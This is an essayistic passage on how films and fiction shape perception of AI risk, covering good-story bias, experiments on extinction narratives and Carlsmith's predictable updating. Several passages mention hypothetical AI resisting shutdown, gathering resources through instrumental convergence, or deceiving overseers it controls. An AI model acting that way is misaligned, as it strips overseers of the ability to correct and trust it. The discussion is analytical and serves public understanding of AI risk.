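Yudkowsky calls the future in *The Matrix*, with its people in capsules, a "100-bit proposition". It takes 98 bits of evidence to make such a story worth discussing, and only nine more to make it nearly certain. Someone who opens by asking whether AI will put us in capsules treats the idea as if we already had those 98 bits, when its only source is a film. The figure of 100 is an illustration, but the point holds for any large number.

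The arithmetic counts against whole plots, but people who mention a film may not mean the whole plot. The claim "Machines more capable than us take over somehow" has few details, and a vast number of different futures would make it true, so it needs much less evidence to be worth considering than a whole plot does.

Starting from a film also affects which questions people ask next. *The Matrix* leads them to ask who would win a war between humans and machines, and makes them less likely to ask how many kinds of mind an AI could have or how much depends on how people first build it. Journalists asked Yudkowsky whether the future would be like *2001* or like Steven Spielberg's *A.I.*, as though those were the only choices. The Borg, the cold cyborgs of *Star Trek*, have the same effect on how people think about brain implants. People who hear about an implant that links brains to computers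 wonder whether the future will contain Borg, rather than asking how anyone knows that such a device makes its users less kind.

The last step explains how a film can affect people who know it is fiction. Viewers of *Terminator 2* did not hide in shelters on 29 August 1997, the date on which Skynet attacks. But when Yudkowsky asks people to suppose that somebody builds a very smart AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film were a historical case. "The movie is not believed, but it is available," he writes. He has caught himself making the same mistake. Someone once cited a character in a Vernor Vinge novel, who had a brain–computer interface and did not seem very powerful, as a sign that such devices would achieve little. Yudkowsky protested that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was defending a fictional character's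 abilities. He allows that an author's choices are some evidence of what the author expects, but he does not count the events of the novel as evidence.

All this rests on conversation and introspection. Yudkowsky mentions experiments in which glimpsing a single word changed people's estimates, and infers from them what a two-hour film might do. Green and Brock offer better support, since they found that labeling a story as fiction made little difference, though their story was not about machines.

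### Good stories and likely ones

Yudkowsky took one of his examples from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom observed that much of what people hear about the future comes from films, television and novels. If this shapes their sense of what is realistic, they will overestimate the probability of futures that make good plots and underestimate the probability of others. He called this good-story bias. As an example, he described a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and with no other civilisation to replace it. Such an extinction might be much more likely than heroes defeating an army of robots, but it "wouldn't be much fun to watch", so studios seldom make such films and the idea comes to seem far-fetched.

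Bostrom's remedy is to raise one's estimate of boring possibilities and lower one's estimate of exciting ones. He thought this might raise the overall estimate of existential catastrophe, because some of the more likely kinds would make poor films. If he is right, disaster films may have taught audiences to expect survivors, rather than leaving them too frightened, as many people assume.

A film in which AI companies manage well enough, regulators do their jobs and everyone gets slightly better software would sell few tickets, so by Bostrom's reasoning people underestimate how likely that outcome is. Good-story bias therefore gives people a reason to think their picture of the future is too dramatic, but they can't infer from it whether they worry too much or too little. Bostrom offered the idea as a supposition and had no data on films. He called the psychology of risk perception "an active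 but rather messy field".

### Hatred, bodies and a fair fight

People who work on AI risk have more specific complaints, and the first is usually that fictional AIs hate humans. Javorsky told Scientific American that people who try to picture a powerful AI tend to imagine a machine with a "Machiavellian soul". The journalist Kelsey Piper said on a podcast in 2021 that stories in which robots "develop a deep loathing for humanity" and arrive with guns had damaged work on AI risk by making the subject sound ridiculous. The technical worry is that a capable system with the wrong goal could be dangerous even if it didn't hate anyone.

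Films also give machines bodies. *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), a report by the Royal Society and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, says this is because film and television need something to show, and because viewers identify easily with robots played by human actors. A real system could do damage through computer networks, or through people it paid or deceived, and someone watching for robot soldiers would miss it.

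Fiction can also mislead people about how a conflict with AI would go. In *The Terminator*, Skynet sends a killer back in time because the human resistance is about to win. If an AI system were far more capable than its opponents, there might be no war at all.

Skluug, a pseudonymous contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, collected remarks like Piper's to disagree with them. Skluug argues that the film and the serious worry rest on the same two ideas, that people may build AI more powerful than themselves and that it may not share their goals. In the second film, Skynet fights back because its operators panic and try to pull the plug, not because it hates anyone. AI researchers call the underlying idea instrumental convergence, meaning that systems with very different goals have the same reasons to protect themselves and gather resources. Critics who remember a hateful AI may be thinking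 of *The Matrix*, in which one of the machines' agents compares humanity to a plague.

The post concedes that the film's time travel is absurd and that its machines never do anything very clever, but argues that smarter machines would make the real danger "worse than Terminator" rather than unlike it. Campaigners who say that AI risk is nothing like the film, and then describe machines exterminating humanity, will probably make their listeners confused or suspicious.

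The experts who complain about Skynet's spontaneous hatred have misremembered *The Terminator*, and skluug is right about Skynet's motive. But their mistake also supports the view that the film misleads people, because if people who think about AI risk for a living remember a machine that hates, ordinary viewers probably do too.

The author responded to several objections in a follow-up. One was that the films spend hours on fights with robots and minutes on how Skynet came about, so anyone who hears "yes, like *The Terminator*" will picture a humanoid robot treading on skulls. The author called this the most glaring hole in the post and agreed that people should ideally picture researchers working on a technical problem. The author also withdrew the charge that denying the likeness is dishonest, since similarity is largely a matter of judgment. Other readers disagreed about tactics. One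 warned that engineers and officials decide quickly whether an idea deserves their time, and that mentioning a film could lose their attention. Another had found that the comparison seldom made the risk less plausible to people and made it feel "more viscerally real". Nobody in the exchange had tested the messages on actual audiences, though one person suggested it.

### Too much superintelligence

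Yudkowsky and Bostrom think that films keep people from taking a real danger seriously. Many scholars in the humanities and social sciences agree that films mislead people about AI, but they worry that the public will become afraid of the wrong thing. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), the statement that accompanied its report, called for more varied portrayals "to secure public confidence in the potential of the technology".

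Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who worked on that report, have also sorted the stories themselves. Cave and Dihal (2019), in *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*, surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and found four hopes, each with a matching fear:

- People live much longer, or lose their identity in the process.
- Machines free them from work, or make them redundant.
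- AI satisfies their desires, or leaves them with no need for one another.
- AI gives them power over their enemies, or turns on them.

Whether a story ends in the hope or the fear depends largely on who has control. *Scary Robots* (Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, 2019) surveyed the British public about these eight visions, and only the prospects of easier lives and longer lives excited people more than they worried them. Respondents also felt they had no control over how AI develops. The survey recorded reactions to short descriptions, so it cannot show that films caused the anxiety.

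According to the Royal Society report, which draws on four workshops with more than 150 experts, false fears could focus debate on humanoid robots and crowd out problems that are harder to turn into a story, such as bias and loss of privacy when machines make decisions about people. Policymakers might also regulate the wrong things because films have influenced the public or the policymakers themselves. As an example of fiction reaching officials, Dihal notes in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL* that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Asimov's laws of robotics, the rules that are supposed to stop his fictional robots from harming people. "The Laws are a storytelling device," she says. Asimov based his plots on the ways they go wrong.

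The workshops also produced some explanations for why the same few stories keep coming back. A story about a contented society lacks the conflict that holds an audience, studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes, and hurried picture editors use the images they already have. In Britain, many news outlets illustrated articles on AI safety with the Terminator. In Japan, the usual picture of an intelligent machine is Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat. This suggests that the killer robot is a habit of particular film industries. All this is better evidence about why certain stories dominate than about how they affect viewers.

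For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 academics who study AI or its future, in the summer of 2020, about which stories are missing. Most complained that AI in the stories people hear either solves every problem or takes over the world. They wanted stories about ordinary uses, such as housework, care for the elderly and wildlife conservation, and about people whom developers seldom consult. One expected the future to be "more like Google than like The Terminator", and another wondered how people would feel about AI if the first story they had met had been *WALL-E*. One interviewee said that superintelligence is easy to talk about because writers have supplied vivid thought experiments, but that this does not make it the greatest risk. By this argument, Tversky and Kahneman's warning about availability applies to people who worry about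 extinction.

Chubb and colleagues acknowledge that they studied experts' opinions about the stories, not the stories themselves. The interviews are also dated. Several interviewees regarded human-level AI as science fiction, and two years earlier the Royal Society had said it was decades or centuries away, if possible at all. Progress since then has weakened this part of the critique, because a story about very capable machines distorts less as real machines become more capable.

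Bory, Natale and Katzenbach (2024), in *Strong and weak AI narratives*, distinguish "strong" narratives, which give AI human or superhuman faculties, from "weak" ones, which deal with systems that already exist. Either kind can be fiction or nonfiction. Steven Soderbergh's *Kimi* (2022), a thriller about a voice assistant, is fiction of the weak kind. The press carried a strong narrative the same year, when Google engineer Blake Lemoine announced that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient. Bory and colleagues think strong narratives draw too much attention away from bias, fabricated images and the use of artists' work without permission. They call for "normalising" AI narratives by putting existing systems at the centre of public debate.

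Their own evidence from politics is mixed. A draft report for the European Parliament suggested thinking of AI as "the fifth element after air, earth, water and fire". Yet the high-risk uses listed in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 include biometric identification, education and border control. The law dealt mainly with existing systems even though grand stories dominated the introductions, which is not what one would expect if the stories had crowded those systems out. The distinction has also become harder to apply. Bory and colleagues class every existing system as weak because each works only in a narrow domain, a description that already fit ChatGPT poorly.

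### Does talk of extinction distract people?

After the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, critics went further and argued that talk of extinction distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar* (2024), a reply to this argument, quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial: "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Also in 2023, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender, two prominent critics of the AI industry, made a similar case in *Scientific American* and also objected that companies and academics with industry funding produce too much of the research on AI.

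The charge combines several claims, any of which could be false on its own. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, examines whether talk of extinction caused each of its supposed effects and whether those effects drew attention away from present harms. The success of ChatGPT, for instance, is a simpler explanation for both the rise in AI investment and the discussion of extinction that accompanied it. The paper grants that such talk could distract people if it were very abstract, concerned only systems that do not yet exist, and openly played down present harms.

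In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the charge in three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. The participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, that presented AI as a catastrophic risk. A second group read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the tone similar across groups.

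In the first experiment, participants judged how capable AI was of causing various harms. In the second, they judged how likely each harm was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the third, they answered all of these questions. The table gives the effect of the catastrophe headlines. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect, adjusted because the researchers tested many hypotheses. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

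| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
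| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

If the headlines had distracted people from present harms, the figures for those harms would be negative. Only one figure is negative, but it narrowly misses statistical significance, and the result did not recur in the larger third experiment. In the first experiment, the catastrophe headlines led people to rate AI as more capable of causing present harms.

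In the third experiment, participants rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe whichever headlines they read, but they rated the impact of the two about equally. Few people would say on reflection that biased software matters as much as the end of humanity, so perhaps participants did not picture the catastrophe when they answered.

These experiments used headlines, which have no characters or plot to absorb a reader, so they cannot settle what effect a film has. Someone rating dangers can also give every one of them nine out of ten, whereas a newspaper has to choose what goes on its front page and a ministry has to divide a limited budget. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly argues that the result is evidence against distraction in individual minds but leaves open what happens to funding and to regulators' attention.

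When Hoes announced the findings on social media, she wrote that people consistently put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* accepts the findings but objects strongly to that phrase. The phrase illustrates a complaint made by Piper and Yudkowsky, that anyone who doubts the danger can dismiss it by calling it science fiction.

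### Other stories to tell

Many who think that films mislead people want better stories, and the Future of Life Institute has paid for some. Teams in its Worldbuilding Competition imagine futures with friendly AI. One entry described a central AI that distributes goods fairly, and another a system of digital nations with no fixed territory. According to Scientific American, the institute also helped set up the Blue Sky Scriptwriting Contest, first held in 2022, for television scripts in which AI treats people fairly. One winning script is set in a town where AI serves all the residents equally, until a once-in-a-generation murder shakes them. The murder fits an observation from the Royal Society's workshops that it is hard to write an engaging utopia.

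A hopeful script also follows a single path and has as many invented details as a grim one. A viewer who concludes from the happy town that AI will turn out well is generalising from fictional evidence as much as one who expects Skynet. Nina Beguš, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, asks for fiction that will "consider machines for what they are", which is closer to what the critics say is missing.

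Yudkowsky would rather keep other people's stories out of discussions of AI risk. He thinks the worst thing about borrowing an author's imagination is that people stop using their own. But relying on their own imagination may be asking a lot of them, because a danger can seem less likely to people who try to picture it and fail, as it did to the students Sherman and colleagues studied.

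## The case that people need stories to feel a danger they have not met

Philosophers worried about the limits of imagination long before AI looked dangerous. They were thinking of the hydrogen bomb, which most people managed to ignore even though it threatened everyone alive.

### Making more than anyone can imagine

The German philosopher Günther Anders argued in *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956) that people can make far more than they can imagine or feel. Someone can mourn one murder victim but not a million. A murderer can repent of a single killing, but a man who drops a bomb on a city has no feeling that matches what he has done, and Anders thought this made the bombing easier. He called modern people inverted Fausts because Faust had boundless feelings and suffered from his finite knowledge and power, whereas people with hydrogen bombs have nearly boundless power and rather small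 feelings.

Psychologists have since studied a similar tendency, called the identifiable victim effect, in which people tend to respond more strongly to one described person than to a statistic about many. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled the experiments in 2016 and found only a very small effect. But most of those experiments were about charitable giving, which may be a poor guide to how people think about everyone dying.

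Anders concluded that "our fear is by far too small". He wrote that when people try to feel more afraid, they fail, are briefly stunned by the failure, and go back to everyday life embarrassed, irritated or even relieved. Thirty years later, the students who tried and failed to imagine an inflamed liver came away thinking they were safer, much as Anders would have expected.

Anders (1957), in *Commandments in the Atomic Age*, added a social explanation. People who do specialised work learn to leave other people's specialities alone, so they leave both the bomb and the fear of it to politicians and generals. He replied that nobody is competent to handle the end of the world, so everyone has the same right to be alarmed. "Have the courage to be afraid," he told his readers, and he wanted them to make others afraid too. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his version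 of the biblical commandment, "Frighten thy neighbor as thyself."

His remedy was to stretch the "moral imagination" through repeated attempts, which he compared to spiritual exercises. He left open whether this could work, and his own experience was not encouraging. According to the website Aphelis, the news of Hiroshima left him in a stupor for years, and when he could finally write about it in the early 1950s, he did little more than confess that he could not picture what people had made.

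Anders treats this gap as part of being human. Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, objects from the left that if everyone suffers from the same failure of imagination, it becomes easy to forget that particular people own the technology, profit from it and decide how to use it. The objection also applies to AI, because a reader who learns to dread advanced AI in general still does not know which company or ministry ought to act differently.

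### A duty to be afraid

Hans Jonas, who like Anders had studied under Martin Heidegger, treated the problem as an ethical one. In *Technology and Responsibility*, an essay from the early 1970s, he argued that earlier moral philosophers could assume that the effects of human actions would not reach far. Modern technology can affect people centuries from now, so he thought people had a duty to seek knowledge on the same scale as their power.

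In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas set out two further duties, to picture the long-range effects of technology and to summon a feeling that fits the picture. He called the second a duty because this kind of fear doesn't come by itself. Someone who meets a bear is afraid without trying, but the victims of a distant catastrophe are strangers, many of them unborn, so people have to make an effort to be moved by what might happen to them.

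Jonas called his method the heuristics of fear, meaning the use of fear to find out what matters. Franzini Tibaldeo (2015) explains in *The Heuristics of Fear* that Jonas thought people know what they don't want much sooner than what they want, so moral philosophers should "consult our fears prior to our wishes". Jonas regarded fear as "an extremely useful first word" in the search for the good but not the last word, and warned against fear that paralyses. He also thought a well-informed science fiction novel could serve as a thought experiment, and gave Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* as an example.

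This is probably the clearest philosophical defence of frightening stories, but it depends heavily on the stories being "well-informed". Jonas also wanted bad forecasts to carry more weight than good ones when the stakes are very high. A novelist can always invent something worse, so anyone who follows that rule without also seeking the knowledge Jonas demanded will be guided by whoever imagines the worst outcome.

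Jonas's appeal to fear also carries a political danger. He wondered in print whether saving the planet might one day require a benevolent tyranny, or a "noble lie" of the kind Plato proposed for keeping citizens in order. Several scholars have called him an eco-authoritarian for this. *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'* (Dinneen, 2014) defends him by arguing that these passages are themselves meant to frighten readers into changing their ways while they still have a choice. Jonas may well have intended this. But if readers need a specialist to tell them whether a philosopher was proposing tyranny or only scaring them with it, the method clearly damages trust.

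### Knowing without believing

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy, who wrote a preface for a French edition of Anders, argued in *Pour un catastrophisme éclairé* (2002) that people often have all the information they need about a coming disaster and still do not believe what they know, so he thinks ignorance is seldom the main obstacle. He borrowed an example from Henri Bergson, who recalled that before August 1914 a great European war had seemed to him both probable and impossible. Once war broke out, it quickly came to seem ordinary.

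More data will not help someone in Bergson's position. Dupuy proposes thinking of the catastrophe as already fixed in the future, so that it becomes real enough for people to try to prevent it. He likes to retell a parable by Anders in which nobody listens to Noah's warnings. Noah puts on sackcloth and ashes, as if mourning a relative. Passers-by ask who is dead, and he tells them that they are, and that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his door and offers to help with the ark, so that the story may become false.

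The parable makes an attractive case for storytelling, because Noah gives his neighbours no new facts about the weather. But it also shows the weakness of Dupuy's cure, because in the Bible the flood is certain and Noah knows it. Nobody knows that an AI catastrophe is certain, and someone who treats a 10% risk as a settled future has come to feel the danger by believing something false. A warning about AI needs to make the danger feel real while still presenting it as a possibility, which is harder to write.

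### "Whirling knives"

The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith has written perhaps the fullest account of what it is like to accept the argument about AI risk and feel nothing. In *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023), he recalls a picnic ten years earlier at which someone from the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, mentioned the danger. Carlsmith laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*, but the other man didn't laugh.

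He later read the arguments, found them strong and went to work at the institute himself, but the risk still "didn't feel real". He pictured burning cities when he thought about nuclear war, and sores and body bags when he thought about engineered diseases, but for AI he had only a vague idea of tiny robots. Late one night he asked someone passing through the office kitchen how he should imagine AI killing everyone, and the person answered "whirling knives".

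Many of his colleagues were in the same state. For a while he took this seriously as a warning about the argument, because if people accept a conclusion but are unmoved by it, perhaps they shouldn't accept it. He later gave this less weight, partly because of two comparisons.

The first comparison is with young men setting off to war. Many would have agreed beforehand that trenches are horrible and that some of their friends would die. But among flags and smiling relatives, they didn't expect it the way they would after a week at the front. Katja Grace, an AI researcher whose conversations shaped the essay, says that "abstraction is a thing about your mind, and not the world". The Second World War, for example, was still abstract to people in 1935.

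Grace's reply rebuts the idea that vagueness is a sign that a danger is unreal, but it is not evidence that the danger is real. Plenty of things that people feared in 1935 were also abstract and never happened.

The second comparison is with death. Everybody knows they will die, yet a patient who sees the scans and hears the doctor estimate the time left in months seems to learn something. The patient now knows roughly when, but much of what changes, such as how precious an ordinary afternoon seems, follows from a fact the patient already knew. Carlsmith calls this "realisation" and treats it as a skill separate from belief. People have long practised it through rituals, such as putting ashes on their foreheads once a year. The comparison also shows that feeling calm can be worthless as evidence of safety, since most people feel on most days as if they will live for ever.

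He found the same thing in his reactions to AI itself. He had expected language models to improve quickly, but he was still startled when they did. He had talked to Siri, Apple's voice assistant, but had never pictured a smarter one, partly because he had tried so hard to keep science fiction out of his thinking. He had assumed that because the real future would not be like a film, it would not be like anything he could imagine, so he imagined nothing. Yudkowsky's advice to keep other people's stories out of the discussion can evidently go wrong this way, even for a professional philosopher.

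### How much a change of mind can be predictable

Carlsmith thinks these surprises often reveal a mistake, and he uses probability theory to show where it lies. Under the theory, people can reasonably predict which way they will change their minds. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should expect to become slightly more confident. But there is also a 1% chance that they will become far less confident, and this unlikely large drop balances the likely small rise. A person's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

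This sets a limit on how worried people can expect to become. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, and let q be the chance that they will ever put it at 10%. Their later probabilities cannot fall below zero, so the average of them is at least q × 10%. That average has to equal 1%:

q × 10% ≤ 1%, so q ≤ 10%

In general, nobody should think there is more than a 1-in-x chance that their probability will ever grow x times larger.

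| Probability of catastrophe now | Possible later probability | Growth | Highest reasonable chance of ever getting there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2 times | 50% |
| 1% | 10% | 10 times | 10% |
| 1% | 50% | 50 times | 2% |
| 0.00002% | 0.2% | 10,000 times | 0.01% |

The figures in the right-hand column are upper limits, reached only if every other outcome brings the person's estimate down to zero. Someone now at 1% who will end at either 10% or 0.5% should see only about a 5% chance of reaching 10%. The last row starts from an estimate once given by David Thorstad, a philosopher sceptical of the risk, who later called even that figure too generous. The limit also applies to pessimists, so someone 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

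Carlsmith's main example concerns GPT-6, which in 2023 was only a hypothetical future model. Imagine a person who thinks it 80% likely that GPT-6 will be "scary smart". If they met such a system, they would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and if GPT-6 turned out less impressive, at 10%. Their overall probability today should therefore be

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%.

From a distance, though, the same person cannot feel how alarming such a system would be and guesses 20% instead of 50%, which brings the total to 18%. They might agree now that, if GPT-6 does prove scary, they will sell a ticket that pays $100 in the event of catastrophe for only $30. They expect the ticket to be worth $20 by then, but when the time comes they will think it is worth $50.

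He found this error in his own work. In a 2021 report he had put the chance of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that anyone would have built the relevant kind of AI by then at 65%. These figures imply that, once such systems existed, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%. But when he imagined facing machines that surpassed people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that figure suggested. He soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

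Growing worry isn't always a mistake, as an example from Grace shows. A man in a boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall there is big enough to kill him, so he puts his risk of death at 8%. If there is no waterfall, he will see a sign saying so a mile downstream. He will probably reach that point, see no sign and raise his estimate to 10%, as he expected. A sceptic about AI can likewise expect to become a little more worried as AI improves. But if the man in the boat sees no sign and raises his estimate to 50%, either his earlier estimate or his new one is wrong.

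All this assumes that the first estimate meant something. Carlsmith imagines somebody badgering a friend for the probability that the next president will be a potato, then calling the friend irrational for changing the answer from one in 10⁵⁰ to one in 10⁴⁰. Many people who tell a pollster that AI catastrophe is almost certain, or almost impossible, have given their answer about as little thought, so it isn't irrational for them to change their minds a great deal later. Carlsmith advises anyone who finds that an old estimate was badly wrong to say "oops" and move on.

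### What a story can justify

A novel about AI contains no new observations of AI, so the events in its plot are not evidence about the real thing. The author's expertise may be some evidence, as Yudkowsky allowed. If readers finish the book more worried, and are right to be, the book must have brought out something they already had reason to believe.

That can happen, because people don't work out everything that follows from their beliefs. Suppose a reader thinks catastrophe is 1% likely and also thinks it 60% likely that companies will build AI far more capable than people. If only such AI could cause the catastrophe, these figures imply a risk of under 2% once it existed, but the reader has probably never done the division. The reader then reads a novel about ministry staff who can no longer tell whether their AI adviser is being honest with them, and who depend on it too heavily to switch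 it off. After considering how safe people would really be in that position, the reader decides the risk would be about 15%. The overall figure should then be 0.6 × 15% = 9%. The rise from 1% to 9% is large, but the original 1% was the error, and a good essay could have exposed it in the same way.

Suppose instead that the AI in the novel hates its makers and hunts them through the building, and the reader again ends up at 15%. The novelist added the hatred, and nothing the reader already believed implied it. The defence therefore fails in this case, even though 15% may happen to be right.

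When a grim novel raises readers' estimate of the danger from AI, they can test the reason by imagining an equally gripping, charming novel about a loyal machine. If it would have lowered their estimate as much as the grim one raised it, they are responding to the writer's skill. A gap in their reasoning that they noticed because of the grim novel should still be clear to them after reading the charming one.

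The limit on predictable changes also applies before someone sees or reads a story. Suppose someone puts the risk at 1% but feels sure that a terrifying film would move them to 10%. Either 1% is too low, and they should raise it now without watching the film, or the film would mislead them, and they should discount its effect in advance. The arithmetic can't determine which is true. Carlsmith generally trusts his later, better-informed self, but he makes an exception for people with a phobia of flying, who should ignore the odds that come to mind once they are on the plane. A frightened viewer may resemble the better-informed self or the phobic flyer.

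Grace also suggested that people may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimates change with whichever part is prominent. Carlsmith says that on some days he cannot see how things could go well, and on others the whole argument sounds oddly specific. A story changes which considerations are prominent. It could remind a reader of one they had been neglecting or push several others out, and the reader could not tell from the experience of reading it which had happened.

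This limit applies only to probabilities. Someone who already puts the risk at 10%, but feels about it roughly as they feel about a distant asteroid, can become much more concerned without changing that estimate. For that person, a story only has to evoke the feeling that would normally accompany such a belief, which is easier.

### What essays leave out

Max Harms, an AI safety researcher and novelist, is the most enthusiastic advocate of fiction in this debate. In a 2025 essay accompanying *Red Heart*, his novel about China and advanced AI, he gives several reasons why stories change minds that essays do not reach. People will read 300 pages of a thriller in a weekend, but most never read that much dry non-fiction without a break. They also argue less with a character than with an author who is plainly trying to convince them. And while experts may disagree about whether a present-day model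 really seeks power or only imitates characters who do, a novelist can decide that the AI in the story does seek power and explore what follows.

Harms quotes a remark by Yudkowsky that sums up the position fairly: "Nonfiction writing conveys facts; fiction writing conveys experiences." An essayist can report that officials would hesitate to shut down an AI that hospitals depended on, while a novelist can make readers want the system left on and then discover why that was a mistake. Mar and Oatley's *The Function of Fiction is the Abstraction and Simulation of Social Experience* offers a psychological version of the idea, in which stories simulate social life and give readers a form of learning through experience. Carlsmith draws a similar contrast between a journalist, who may have the correct casualty figures, and a soldier, who knows what a casualty is. A war novel might give readers something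 between the two kinds of knowledge, at least if its author had talked to soldiers.

Harms's evidence is mostly testimony. Several people who work on AI safety have told him that his earlier novel *Crystal Society* alerted them to the risk. One reader replied to his essay that the novel's trilogy had helped them grasp a few important concepts and led them to Bostrom's work. Another recalled a 2014 reunion of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning. Someone there wanted a question that would split the room in half, and asking whether people had come because of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* did so. That book is fan fiction by Yudkowsky, who also warned against generalising from fictional evidence.

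These reports are strong evidence that some people first took the danger seriously because of a story. They don't show how often this happens, since readers who were bored or unpersuaded rarely write to the author. Harms concedes that for everyone who chose a career because of a story, there are several who did not. *Art and civic values*, a commentary on fiction and citizenship, objects that philosophers who praise fiction for enlarging the mind have rarely acknowledged that the claim needs serious empirical support.

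Harms is frank about the drawbacks. He calls most of these advantages "dual-use", a term for technology with both civilian and military applications, because a writer can use them to spread falsehoods as easily as truths. Films, for example, have wrongly taught people that a bullet throws its victim backwards and that a silencer makes a gun quiet. Harms himself once told an important stranger at a party that the Disney company didn't own Disney World. He had read this in a science fiction novel years earlier and had come to remember it as a surprising fact.

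Lower defensiveness is the only advantage that Harms suggests might not be dual-use. That seems too generous, since readers who don't argue with a character's good ideas may not argue with the bad ones either. In Green and Brock's experiments, the most absorbed readers marked the fewest passages as false. Harms also lists the conjunction fallacy among fiction's strengths, because details make a story feel as though it came from someone who knows the real world. He is right that this helps writers persuade people, but the same fallacy misled the forecasters in Istanbul, so a writer who wants readers to judge the risk accurately should try to counteract it.

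Harms advises writers to point out uncertainty inside the story. Before revealing how the plot resolves an open question, such as whether an AI will obey an order to shut down, the writer can draw attention to the question and let readers think it through. Readers then practise on the problem even if the author's answer turns out to be wrong. Harms thinks this matters most on subjects readers know too little about to catch mistakes, which is also where he thinks stories have the most to teach. Very few people know how a modern AI system works, and he can find almost no fiction that reflects it.

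### Whether calm is a reason for doubt

Carlsmith's first reaction to his own calm deserves more consideration than he gives it. Clever people have argued themselves into many strange beliefs, and a lack of feeling may have kept some of them from acting on the worst ones. Carlsmith agrees that gut feeling can be an important defence, and he advises readers to be more wary than usual of anyone who asks them to ignore it, including him.

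Calm about a danger is weak evidence about the world when it comes from having nothing to picture, as Carlsmith's did in the Oxford kitchen. Gut feelings can also change for poor reasons. Carlsmith once read about an experiment in which researchers put 25 AI characters into a simulated village, where the characters organised a Valentine's Day party. He at once felt more inclined to believe that he was living in a simulation. But he would already have thought it very likely that he would see such an experiment one day, so the paper should hardly have affected him.

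Calm is better evidence when it survives a clear and realistic picture of the danger. A nervous flyer who relaxes after learning what turbulence does to an aircraft probably judges the risk more accurately than before. On this view, an honest story about AI lets readers find out whether their calm lasts, and some of them should finish it less worried than they began. Carlsmith accepts this for real encounters with AI. If he one day meets a very advanced system and it doesn't frighten him, he will count that as evidence that he had been missing something. A storyteller who would regard a reassured reader as a failure is campaigning, however sincerely, and readers are entitled to discount the story.

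### The price of feeling it

Feeling a danger may do a person more harm than good, even when the danger is real and the story about it is accurate. *A note of caution on believing things on a gut level* (2023), written by a student named Nathan in response to Carlsmith, describes what happened when he came to feel both that he would die one day and that AI might kill everyone. He became depressed, deferred his exams and lost much of his motivation to work. He ran his university's effective altruism group badly, although it existed partly to get people working on such problems. He cared less about helping others and more about protecting himself, and he thought less clearly. But he also examined his beliefs about AI more closely, and he thinks they improved a little.

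He is careful not to generalise. He has a history of obsessive rumination, he had other troubles at the time, and his fear of death arrived together with his fear of AI, so nobody can separate their effects. Someone else in the discussion knew of other people whose mental health had suffered after they absorbed pessimistic views of AI. These few anecdotes from a small community show that such harm happens, and that it can affect people already working on the problem, but they cannot show how common it is.

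Nathan had always been good at acting on beliefs he did not feel, so he had little to gain from feeling them. Many people are not, and for them concern may be what turns agreement into a donation, a vote or a change of career. But concern can only have that effect if the person has some way to act on it. A researcher can change projects, and a minister can change a law. For a pensioner who lies awake over AI after a television drama, the main effect is lost sleep. Anders would reply that everyone can at least warn others. That is true, but if nobody did anything else, the warnings would mainly spread the worry.

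Carlsmith replied that doing this well in practice is a separate question from what it is reasonable to believe, and that both matter. He had already warned in his essay that making such horrors vivid isn't always productive, and that the right approach varies from person to person. A reader can follow that advice by closing the book, but a film-maker who reaches millions of people at once can't adjust how vivid the film is for each viewer.

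### The wrong picture

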